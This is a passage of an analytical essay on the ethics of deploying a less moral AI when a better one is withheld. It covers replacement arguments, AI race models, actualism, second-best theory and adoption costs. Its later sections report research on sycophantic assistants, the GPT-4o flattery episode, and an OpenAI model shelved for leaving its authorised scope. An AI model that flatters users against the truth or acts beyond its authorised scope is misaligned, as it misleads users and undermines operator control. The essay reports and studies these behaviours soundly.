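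The Effective Altruism Forum summary *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* reports a more specific charge. Anthropic's leaders allegedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier. If the charge is accurate, some early supporters were comparing reckless leaders with a cautious follower, when the company they supported would go on to compete for the lead. That wouldn't show that the world would be safer without Anthropic.

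Comparison with the alternatives can't always justify deploying a model, because a powerful model could be safer than all its rivals and still not be safe enough. In *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the most important question is whether the constitution will work, and remarks that "only sometimes do you get to respond, ‘compared to what alternative?’"

### George and the more zealous chemist

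Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, gives the best-known case of someone urged to take harmful work because a worse person would otherwise do it. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research, but the colleague points out that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the post will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the work more zealously.

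A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, since the research will then go more slowly. Williams objects that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George's opposition to these weapons is among the commitments that make up his life. He thinks it can't be right to ask George to set that opposition aside simply because another man's plans mean that accepting would have better consequences.

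The colleague's argument also sets no limit on how much harm George may do, provided that the other man would do slightly more. The other man may be justifying himself in the same way by pointing to a third applicant. Even someone who cares only about outcomes should want to know how likely the replacement is. If George would advance the research by ten units a year and his rival by fifteen, accepting slows the work only if the chance that the rival gets the job is more than two in three. If the chance is lower, refusing slows it more, because the laboratory may leave the post empty. Most people who use this argument in real life don't know who would replace them.

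Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, separates two excuses that people often confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each stealing one villager's lunch. The following week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover infers that tiny harms still count as fractions of the total harm.

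The other excuse is that someone else will do it anyway. Glover takes this more seriously, because if it is true, the victims are no worse off. He contrasts it with what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover is wary of this principle, which can put a person's moral purity before other people's welfare. But he does want to count side effects, including how one person's participation affects what others are willing to do.

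An AI developer can use either excuse, but the two excuses need different replies. "Another company would have built it" is a factual claim that may be true. "We only speed things up a little" is the bandits' argument that a small contribution doesn't matter.

### What a designer may program

George would be doing the research himself, whereas a designer's choices take effect later, through a machine. Some philosophers think this changes what is permissible. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* argues against the rule that we may program a machine to do something only if an impartial person in the same situation would be allowed to do it. Programming a machine gives it a disposition, and it can be right to create a disposition that it would be wrong to act on. For example, a police department might announce that its robots will respond to any kidnapping by killing the hostages along with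 the kidnappers. If the announcement deterred nearly all kidnappings, programming the robots this way might be permissible, even though it would be wrong for any officer to order such an attack.

A second argument depends on what the designer can't know. Three unconscious patients with different blood types have a disease that will kill two of them, and which two depends on how it develops. A drug would save those two and kill the third. Once the doctor knows which patient would have survived, giving the drug means killing a healthy person to save two others, which most people would balk at. But if a designer must program a medical robot before the disease develops, it seems permissible to have it give the drug, because this reduces each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three.

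The philosopher Johann Frick disagrees. His test requires every stage of a procedure, including any that a machine carries out, to be justifiable to each person when it happens. The paper replies that once people have decided to build, program and deploy the machine, nothing that happens afterwards can be either justified or unjustified.

If the paper is right, a designer of military robots may have more latitude than a soldier. Before the fighting starts, nobody knows which civilians will die, so a robot that lowers the risk for all of them is in each one's interest. The paper claims only that this gives some justification, which again depends on the baseline, because a civilian whose town the army would otherwise have left alone gains nothing from the robot.

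Designers of widely used machines also can't dismiss a case as too rare. If each car has a 0.01% chance of ever facing a particular kind of collision, a company that sells 100,000 of them has only about a 0.0045% chance that none will. The argument also doesn't help George, or a company deciding whether to build a dangerous model, because it relaxes only the constraints on what the machine does. The decision to build it is still fully open to judgement.

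### When every entrant reasons this way

Suppose each developer is right about its rivals and enters the race for that reason. *Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models what can happen next. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to one another.

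If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, *n* teams will settle on

s = μ / (ne)

or on full safety if that number is greater than 1. At this level, a team that cuts its precautions slightly gains as much from the better chance of winning as it loses from the added danger when it would have won anyway. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take every precaution, three teams choose a safety level of two thirds, and four choose one half. Nobody in the model is reckless by temperament. The third team makes the other two less careful simply by giving them more competition.

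Anthropic's argument concerns a newcomer that is more careful than its rivals, so this report extends the model to include a newcomer that takes every precaution whatever the others do. The other teams then choose their best level of safety in response. With the same values of μ and *e*, the risk of disaster is as follows.

| Teams already racing | No newcomer | Newcomer like the others | Newcomer that takes every precaution |
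|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Three | 33% | 50% | 32% |

In the model, adding a perfectly safe third team to a race between two teams that would have been careful makes matters worse, because the first two cut their precautions to stay ahead of it. If three teams are already cutting corners, adding a perfectly safe fourth helps very slightly, since its precautions slow it down and it wins only about one race in twenty. The argument that "it is coming regardless" can therefore justify joining a race that is already dangerous, but the benefit is small and quickly becomes a harm if the newcomer relaxes its standards to keep up.

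Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that information can raise the risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, again capped at 1. If it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it by being less careful. With two teams and the same values as before, the average risk of disaster rises from zero to about 42%. This version is probably closer to the real industry, where companies publish benchmark results within hours of a release. But the model is very simple. It assumes a single winner and an all-or-nothing disaster, and leaves out anything a careful company might achieve by sharing its safety research or lobbying for regulation.

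### Two decisions in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the development of more capable models to safeguards. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

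This makes the policy depend on the baseline. If Anthropic is well ahead, a pause delays its model but lets nobody worse take its place. If a less careful rival is close behind, the rival's model may arrive first. The reasoning is coherent, and a company that always paused alone might soon have no influence on the frontier. But the leader in the second version of the race model behaves the same way, becoming less cautious as its lead shrinks. If several companies adopt the same rule and are roughly level, none will pause, and each will be able to cite the others as its reason.

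Anthropic has since paused some work anyway. In August 2026 it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators within the companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, and ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match it. That commitment falls well short of an agreement on pace, which would change the baseline by letting a company slow down without losing its place to a faster rival.

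OpenAI made a different decision the same month. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. As far as public reports show, the release was still shelved in early October.

The withheld model here, GPT-6.1 Astra, was the less well-behaved one, so the case is nearly the reverse of Machine B's. Its most obvious replacement was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release in early September. Withholding the new model probably prevented some harm if customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, but it may have prevented none if they moved to a competitor's model that behaved worse. OpenAI could have used that second possibility as a reason to release the model, but it didn't.

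## What follows if the better machine is never deployed

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved badly. Machine B behaves very well, so there must be another reason it is never deployed. Whether its absence counts in A's favour depends partly on that reason.

Perhaps nobody can build B, even if engineers can describe how it would behave. Faulting A for falling short of B would then be like faulting a painkiller for not being a cure that nobody has discovered. Even if B can be built, buyers may refuse it because it costs too much or tells them things they would rather not hear. The law may forbid it, for instance by banning machines from advising on medical treatment, or a competitor may take the whole market first. Or the developer may be able to release B to willing users but decide not to because A earns more.

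An obstacle to deploying B excuses only the people who can't remove it. B's developer can't lift a legal ban, but the legislators who keep the ban in force can't defend A by pointing out that B is illegal. Similarly, a hospital has a good reason to buy A if B isn't for sale, but the company refusing to sell B can't give that reason.

Suppose a company has finished both A, the slightly morally desirable machine, and B, the more moral one. It could release B now, but it has enough computers to run only one machine. It reasons that it should release A because B will never be released and A is better than nothing. Both premises are true, but the first is true only because the company is about to make it true. An outsider can treat the company's refusal to release B as evidence about the future, but the company can't, because it is still deciding whether to refuse. If this reasoning worked, it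 could justify almost any decision. A doctor could defend prescribing the weaker of two drugs by correctly predicting that she won't prescribe the stronger one.

### Professor Procrastinate

The question is harder when B needs more work and the company knows that it probably won't follow through. A standard philosophical case of this kind is Professor Procrastinate, from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). He is invited to review a book, and he is the best person for the job and has the time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, although nothing would prevent him from writing it, and the book would get a very late review or none. That would be worse than if he had declined and left the job to someone else.

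The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines the two main answers. According to *actualism*, a person ought to do something at a given time if and only if she can do it then and what would happen if she did is better than what would happen if she did anything else open to her. Procrastinate should therefore decline. According to *possibilism*, a person ought to do something if and only if it is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Procrastinate should therefore accept, because accepting and then writing the review is the best series of acts he can perform.

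Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether Procrastinate's predictable failure counts when he decides what to do now, even if they agree about everything he is able to do.

A developer could be in the same position. Suppose it has staff for only one project. It can release A, which would prevent 100,000 serious harms, or drop A and spend a year finishing B. If it then released B, and B reached only a fifth of A's volume, B would prevent 200,000,000 × 50/10,000 = 1,000,000 harms. But the managers know that when the year was up they would shelve B to protect a more profitable product, and the company would have prevented nothing. An actualist would tell it to release A. A possibilist would tell it to drop A, finish B and release it. (If the company could release A now and B next year without either getting in the other's way, both would tell it to release A now.)

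### Does a predictable failure excuse the developer?

The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own bad tendencies. A company prone to shelving good machines would have no duty to finish B, though a conscientious company would. In the encyclopedia's harsher example, a murderer could easily kill nobody today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will in fact kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he should kill someone today.

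Possibilism has the opposite fault, since acting on it can lead to disaster. If the company drops A in favor of B and then shelves B, it has taken the first step that possibilism requires, and 100,000 people whom A would have protected are harmed. Possibilists reply that the company has an unconditional obligation to finish and release B, and a conditional obligation to release A given that it won't release B.

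Possibilists such as Fred Feldman also separate what a person ought to do from what others should advise. Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Similarly, an employee who is sure that her company will shelve B may do the most good by pressing it to release A. Her advice can be right even if the company is wrong to shelve B.

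Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but their version doesn't fully excuse the company either. They hold that what someone ought to do depends on which set of options one is asking about, a point that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes from their paper. Of its options for this year, the company ought to release A, but of its options for the next two years, it ought to finish and release B. It can't do both, but it can avoid doing wrong by finishing and releasing B. Dropping A would then not lead to nothing, so the company would never have had a duty to release A.

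This reply depends on there being a definite fact about what the company would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) considers the more realistic case in which failure is only very likely. Even if Procrastinate accepts and writes the review, he was very unlikely to write it, so the reason for declining still holds. The post concludes that he ought to decline, although it would be desirable for him to violate that duty by accepting and then writing the review. With the figures above, dropping A prevents more harm on average only if the company has more than a 10% chance of releasing B, but the company can raise that chance itself.

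How far the company can raise the chance of releasing B, the better machine, seems to matter more than the prediction that it won't release it. Holly Smith, who first described a version of the Procrastinate case in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman, also imagined a driver called Jones in a tunnel behind a slow truck. Jones is about to change lanes illegally. If she changes lanes, she will disrupt traffic less by accelerating. If she stays in her lane and accelerates, she will hit the truck. It would be absurd to tell her to accelerate because she is going to change lanes, when she could stay in her lane and not accelerate. She controls both choices at the same moment, so she can't treat either as settled when deciding the other. A company that could release B this afternoon is in Jones's position, and can't treat its refusal to release B as settled when deciding about A.

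*Objective consequentialism and avoidable imperfections* (2013) extends this to acts at different times. It argues that if what Jones will do doesn't affect what she has most reason to do in the tunnel, the simpler theory is that the same holds in cases like Procrastinate's. That argument seems too quick, because Jones can stay in her lane just by deciding to, whereas Procrastinate may sincerely resolve today to write the review and still not write it in March.

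An intermediate view, *securitism*, allows for this difference. In Douglas Portmore's version, a person's options are the courses of action she would carry out if she now had the right intentions and attitudes, provided she can have them. If a company could guarantee B's release today by signing a binding contract with a hospital chain, then releasing B is one of its options, and its reluctance is no excuse. If a new owner will take over in six months and shelve B whatever the present managers do, releasing A may be the best course they can secure, though the new owner couldn't use this to defend shelving B.

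Actualism is sometimes stricter than possibilism. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who can give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that well-off people should give much more. He will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits the games, because he could play them and still give, but actualism requires him to read. By the same reasoning, actualism requires a company that knows it tends to shelve good machines to hand the decision to an outside board now, if that would get B released. Possibilism would allow the company to keep the decision.

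Michael McKinsey's theory of ranked obligations describes the company's position without excusing it. In an example like his, a man can press no button or one of three, which kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses the button that kills two, he fails in his first obligation, to press nothing, and in his second, to press only the button that kills one, though killing three would have been worse. A company that could release B but releases A fails in one obligation, and a company that releases neither fails in two. So A can be better than nothing, and that can still be a poor defence for withholding B.

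### Improvement without an ideal

Even if the company was wrong to withhold B, everyone else needs to know whether A is an improvement. Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare two arrangements without first working out what perfect justice would be. La Vie des idées (2010) discusses the example that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with McKinley. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, reports a similar example about art, that people can judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would look like. On this view, a regulator doesn't need a theory of the perfectly moral machine to establish that A prevents more harm than its users' other sources of advice.

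La Vie des idées suggests a possible reply, which is that everyone agrees to measure mountains by height, but people disagree about whether to judge justice by liberty or by collective happiness, so choosing the standard is part of the problem. The same difficulty would arise in comparing an assistant that told more users the truth with one that left more of them content. But this is only an argument for agreeing on a standard, which requires much less than a complete picture of the ideal machine.

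A. John Simmons raises a different objection in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*. He defends John Rawls's approach, which starts with a theory of the perfectly just society and uses it to guide decisions about unjust ones. Simmons argues that a local gain can lead away from the ideal, just as climbing the nearest hill can take a climber away from the highest summit.

This counts against A only if B is reachable. If B is impossible, A can't lead anyone away from it, and Simmons's objection fails. But if B would never be deployed *because* A had taken its market, the objection stands. The defense of A therefore works only if B would never be deployed even without A.

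### Rugged landscapes and the second best

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus pictures possible societies as points on a mountain range, where similar societies lie close together and height represents justice. If each institution contributed to justice separately, there would be a single smooth slope, and every improvement would also be a step towards the summit. But institutions interact, and a change that helps alongside one set of laws may do harm alongside another, so the landscape is rugged and has many peaks. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (2018), Gaus concludes that people are then almost certain to face what he calls "The Choice" between improving things locally and pursuing the ideal.

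In *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Holbo (2016) summarizes Gaus's advice as climbing the mountain you are on, because you probably can't see the highest one from here. People know their immediate surroundings best, and may change their minds about the ideal as they get closer to it. Having a wider variety of people look only partly helps, because a diverse society may see more of the landscape but disagrees about what to look for (*Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, 2017).

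This favours A to the extent that B is far away and poorly understood. A society can't easily visit a distant peak to see how high it is, but a developer can test B on a few thousand volunteers while everyone else keeps using A. Developers face The Choice mainly when there is money or a market for only one machine. Wiens (2017), writing about Gaus's book, warns that a metaphor can hide parts of a subject if people let it define the subject. The landscape metaphor suggests a single party of climbers, for example, but several companies can pursue different designs at once.

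The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a theorem about the same kind of interaction in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, it is in general no longer best to meet the others.

Suppose a single company sells a chemical. Buyers would pay £120 for the first tonne and £1 less for each further tonne. Each tonne costs £20 to make and does £40 of damage to a river. In the ideal market, competition would bring the price down to the sellers' cost, and a charge of £40 a tonne would add the damage to that cost. This market has neither competition nor a charge. The table gives the net benefit to everyone, including the people who use the river.

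| | No pollution charge | Charge of £40 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| One seller | £1,750 | £1,350 |
| Competing sellers | £1,000 | £1,800 |

A monopolist already sells less than buyers would take at a competitive price, which happens to limit the pollution. The pollution charge alone cuts output from 50 tonnes to 30, which is too little, while competition alone raises it to 100, which is too much. The two reforms together do good, but either one alone does harm, so the unreformed market is one of Gaus's lower peaks.

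Moral machines could work the same way. B may be good because it is candid and passes dangerous cases to a trained counsellor. A developer who copied only the candour might produce an assistant that tells a woman bluntly how likely her partner is to attack her, but doesn't refer her to a counsellor. The theorem means that a real developer can't show that its machine is an improvement by pointing to the features it shares with a better one. It doesn't imply that partial reforms usually fail, and it doesn't count against A, which is better than the baseline by assumption.

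### What an undeployed machine can still do

B's value of zero in the volume argument covers only the harms that B itself would prevent. It leaves out any effect B has on other machines or on the people who build and regulate them.

B's most direct effect is through the methods engineers learn from it. If those methods raise A's rate from 1 to 1.1 harms prevented per 10,000 consultations, A prevents another 10,000 harms over its billion consultations. If they double A's rate, B's contribution equals all the harm A would have prevented without it. These gains depend on both machines, since B's methods would prevent nothing if engineers didn't apply them to a widely used machine.

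B can also show what is feasible. A regulator who hears that no assistant can reliably recognise a user in danger can more easily dispute that if one already does so in a laboratory. In many American states, a person injured by a product can win in court by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, even if that design was never sold. A company that shelves B may therefore be creating evidence against A, although how far these rules cover software is still unsettled. If the company keeps B in working order instead of deleting it, it can still release B later.

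Anthropic held back a finished machine in 2022, though only temporarily. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Dario Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and chose not to release it for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive". NDTV adds that he worried about pushing other companies to launch models without proper safety checks, and that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in the market. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Claude in March 2023.

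Amodei's reason for withholding Claude was a prediction about other companies, not his own, so it isn't the excuse Procrastinate might offer. What the restraint achieved is less clear. ChatGPT set off a race anyway, so withholding Claude can have delayed one by several months at most. The delay may have been useful, but the public evidence for the decision is largely the account of an executive with an interest in how it looks. That account also doesn't show that the early Claude behaved better than ChatGPT, which it must have done to count as an example of B.

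The effect on methods is clearer. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that one of the big ideas behind Claude was *constitutional AI*. Most chatbots at the time learned from people who rated their answers. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and a model also does much of the rating. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, three months before it released Claude, so other developers could already study it and apply it to their own machines.

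An unreleased machine can also do harm through its influence on others. A few outsiders have guessed that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If they are right, Claude helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid by not releasing it. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping its better machine secret, but then other developers can't learn from it and regulators can't use it as a standard.

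## Whether more moral machines are harder to deploy

Machine B might go unused for reasons unrelated to its morals, such as a high price or slow replies. The comparison with A is more troubling if people turn B down because it behaves well. A machine's *adoption loss* is the deployment volume it loses because it is more moral. This includes users who leave an assistant because it tells them they owe somebody an apology, but not those who leave because it takes a minute to answer.

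Suppose B's developer could set its assistant's candour anywhere between A's and B's, and every increase drove some users away.

| Harms prevented per 10,000 consultations | Consultations (millions) | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Machine A) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 800 | 800,000 |
| 25 | 500 | 1,250,000 |
| 40 | 200 | 800,000 |
| 50 (Machine B) | 0 | 0 |

The best version to release falls between the most popular and the most moral. It has half of A's volume and half of B's improvement, and it prevents more than twelve times as many harms as A. In general, making a machine slightly more moral prevents more harms as long as each 1% increase in its improvement over the baseline reduces its volume by less than 1%.

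Preventing one more harm per 10,000 consultations would double A's improvement, so under this rule the change is worthwhile unless it cuts the developer's volume by half or more. A large loss of adoption can therefore still be too small to justify releasing a machine with as little improvement as A.

If better behaviour attracts users instead, the developer does not have to choose between morality and adoption, and the most moral version is also the best one to release.

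### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

The best-known evidence that more moral machines are harder to get people to adopt is about self-driving cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed about 1,900 Americans online, in six studies, about what a car should do if it can save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. In the first study, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 for protecting the passenger at all costs to 100 for minimising deaths, and the median answer was 85. In the next study, only 23% of people approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, so respondents seem to have valued the number of lives saved rather than self-sacrifice itself.

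Participants were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save others. In the third study, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with another person. Their median likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers was 50 out of 100, but it was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

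Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is better off in a car that puts him first. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, but most respondents disliked the idea of such a law. In the final study, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and his co-authors therefore warn that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying cars that are safer in every other way.

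The volume formula supports the warning. If sales fell in the same proportion as those medians, the regulated cars would drive 36% as many miles, and they would have to save 2.8 times as many lives per mile to save the same number overall. A rule about sacrificing passengers can't achieve that, because the situations it covers are very rare, while the car's other safety equipment prevents ordinary crashes every day.

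It is unclear whether sales would fall that far. The participants earned 25 cents each, weren't necessarily representative of Americans, and were considering a product that nobody could yet buy. They also had to picture a relative's certain death, whereas a real buyer would face a minute chance of it and might care more about the price. Bonnefon and colleagues say that they measured opinion at the very start of a public debate and that it may change.

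How much a self-sacrificing car deters buyers may also depend on who is in it. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), the same data show a slight preference for the self-sacrificing car among people who imagined riding alone, and most cars carry only the driver. But somebody who commutes alone and drives his children at weekends will probably choose one car for both, so his preference when alone may not decide which car he buys. Robotaxis may weaken the dilemma more, because their passengers don't choose the algorithm and few are likely to ask about it before a short ride.

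### Assistants that flatter

People choose their AI assistants, and researchers have observed them choosing. The moral fault here is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they don't deserve it.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave eleven leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

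They then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose assistant endorsed their behaviour were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Two further experiments, in which about 1,600 people read replies to imaginary quarrels, gave similar results. Whether readers were told that a person or a machine had written the reply made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement.

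Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, but the incentive to keep it looks modest. If a 13% greater willingness to return meant 13% more conversations, the candid assistant would still have about 88% as many conversations as the flatterer. It would do more good overall if the benefit of each conversation, compared with not asking for advice, were just over 13% larger. That threshold would be easy to meet if the flatterer provides no benefit, and it may not. Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical agreement could leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice.

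One weakness of these experiments is that the alternative to flattery was disapproval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), there was also a neutral option. 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then said which they would most like to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred to be challenged were more likely to mention objective advice.

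The preference matters more if it lasts. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the flattering assistant felt increasingly understood by it and became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference is small, but a customer who felt it would have no obvious reason to blame the assistant and stop using it.

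Some newer evidence suggests that users care less about flattery than these experiments imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three large collections of comparisons in which people had picked the better of two or more answers. (Most of the team work at Meta, which has its own assistant.) A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the agreement was warranted. In all three collections, the chosen and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In the one with the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often largest when the user was right, in which case agreement isn't a fault.

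One result that matters for an adviser on personal dilemmas is not visible in the averages. When the user had made a mistaken claim about morality or a relationship, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers from competing models. Among recruited annotators in five countries, it had a disadvantage of 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the results differ partly because the two groups had different ideas of what they were judging. Arena visitors are more like customers than paid annotators are, so the Arena figure is probably the better guide to what a candid assistant would lose.

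### GPT-4o

OpenAI saw the same preference among its own users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of the model praising absurd plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had released it anyway.

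The trial users and the public may not have disagreed as much as this suggests. Many of the critics were judging screenshots of other people's conversations, much as survey respondents judge how other people's cars should behave, while the trial users were judging a machine they used themselves.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

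That figure is weak evidence that adoption barely suffered, because most users could not select the old model. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it, and they had to look for it in a menu. The complaints are also hard to interpret, because GPT-5 differed from its predecessor in many ways besides flattery. People can also miss a familiar model without wanting it to lie to them, and their attachment makes any model harder to replace, whether it is good or bad.

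OpenAI's attempt to fix the problem with warmth raises the possibility that a developer could make an assistant candid without losing users by making it friendlier. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives little support to this. In it, 804 people read replies that were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the warm tone did not make them significantly more willing to return. But each person read only one reply, and it was about somebody else's problem. Since people in the other trial chose the flattering assistant because they felt understood, an assistant that showed it understood a user's side of a quarrel before disagreeing might keep more users, though neither team tested this.

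The episode also shows that the number of users a developer loses by making a machine more moral depends on the alternatives available. A user who dislikes a candid assistant can switch to a flattering rival or stop consulting machines. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o and lose few customers if they saw no better source of flattery elsewhere. If a regulator required candour of every developer, users would have no flattering rival to switch to, and each company might keep nearly all of them. The law in the car survey did worse because buyers could still choose to drive themselves.

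### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A customer can also reject a supplier for restricting how its product is used. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic didn't allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

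Department officials said they wanted neither of the forbidden uses, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. They objected to a private company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind, because the government can legally buy scattered records about people and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

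On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Defense Department's classified networks. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law. As of that ruling, Anthropic could work for other agencies but not on the department's contracts, and the litigation continued.

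Anthropic plainly lost volume because of its limits, but it is less clear that a less moral machine took its place. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics replied that the wording relied on existing law and would restrain the department very little. If OpenAI was right, the two suppliers' machines would do much the same things, and Anthropic lost the work over who had the final say. If the critics were right, the people whom the limits protected became worse off when Anthropic left, which is the harm that the volume argument predicts. Besides taking its business elsewhere, the department applied a supply-chain label, which discourages other companies from using the product, so some of the lost volume reflects a government's power rather than buyers' preferences.

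The refusal may have increased Claude's use among the public. By the next day, its app topped Apple's US chart of free apps. Publicity alone could explain some of that, but the surveillance limit also protected these new users, whereas it restrained the department as a customer.

### When good behaviour brings more use

Some researchers claim that morality helps a machine to spread, but there is little evidence for this. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) argues that machines able to follow human moral norms could work safely in many more places. Most people wouldn't want a robot cleaner that might break a vase or hurt the cat, however well it cleans. Ecoffet and Lehman give this argument as their reason for doing the research, but they didn't test it. Their machines act only in simple simulated dilemmas, where nobody has to decide whether to buy one.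 *Artificial Moral Agents*, a literature review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, makes a similar claim, also without data on adoption.

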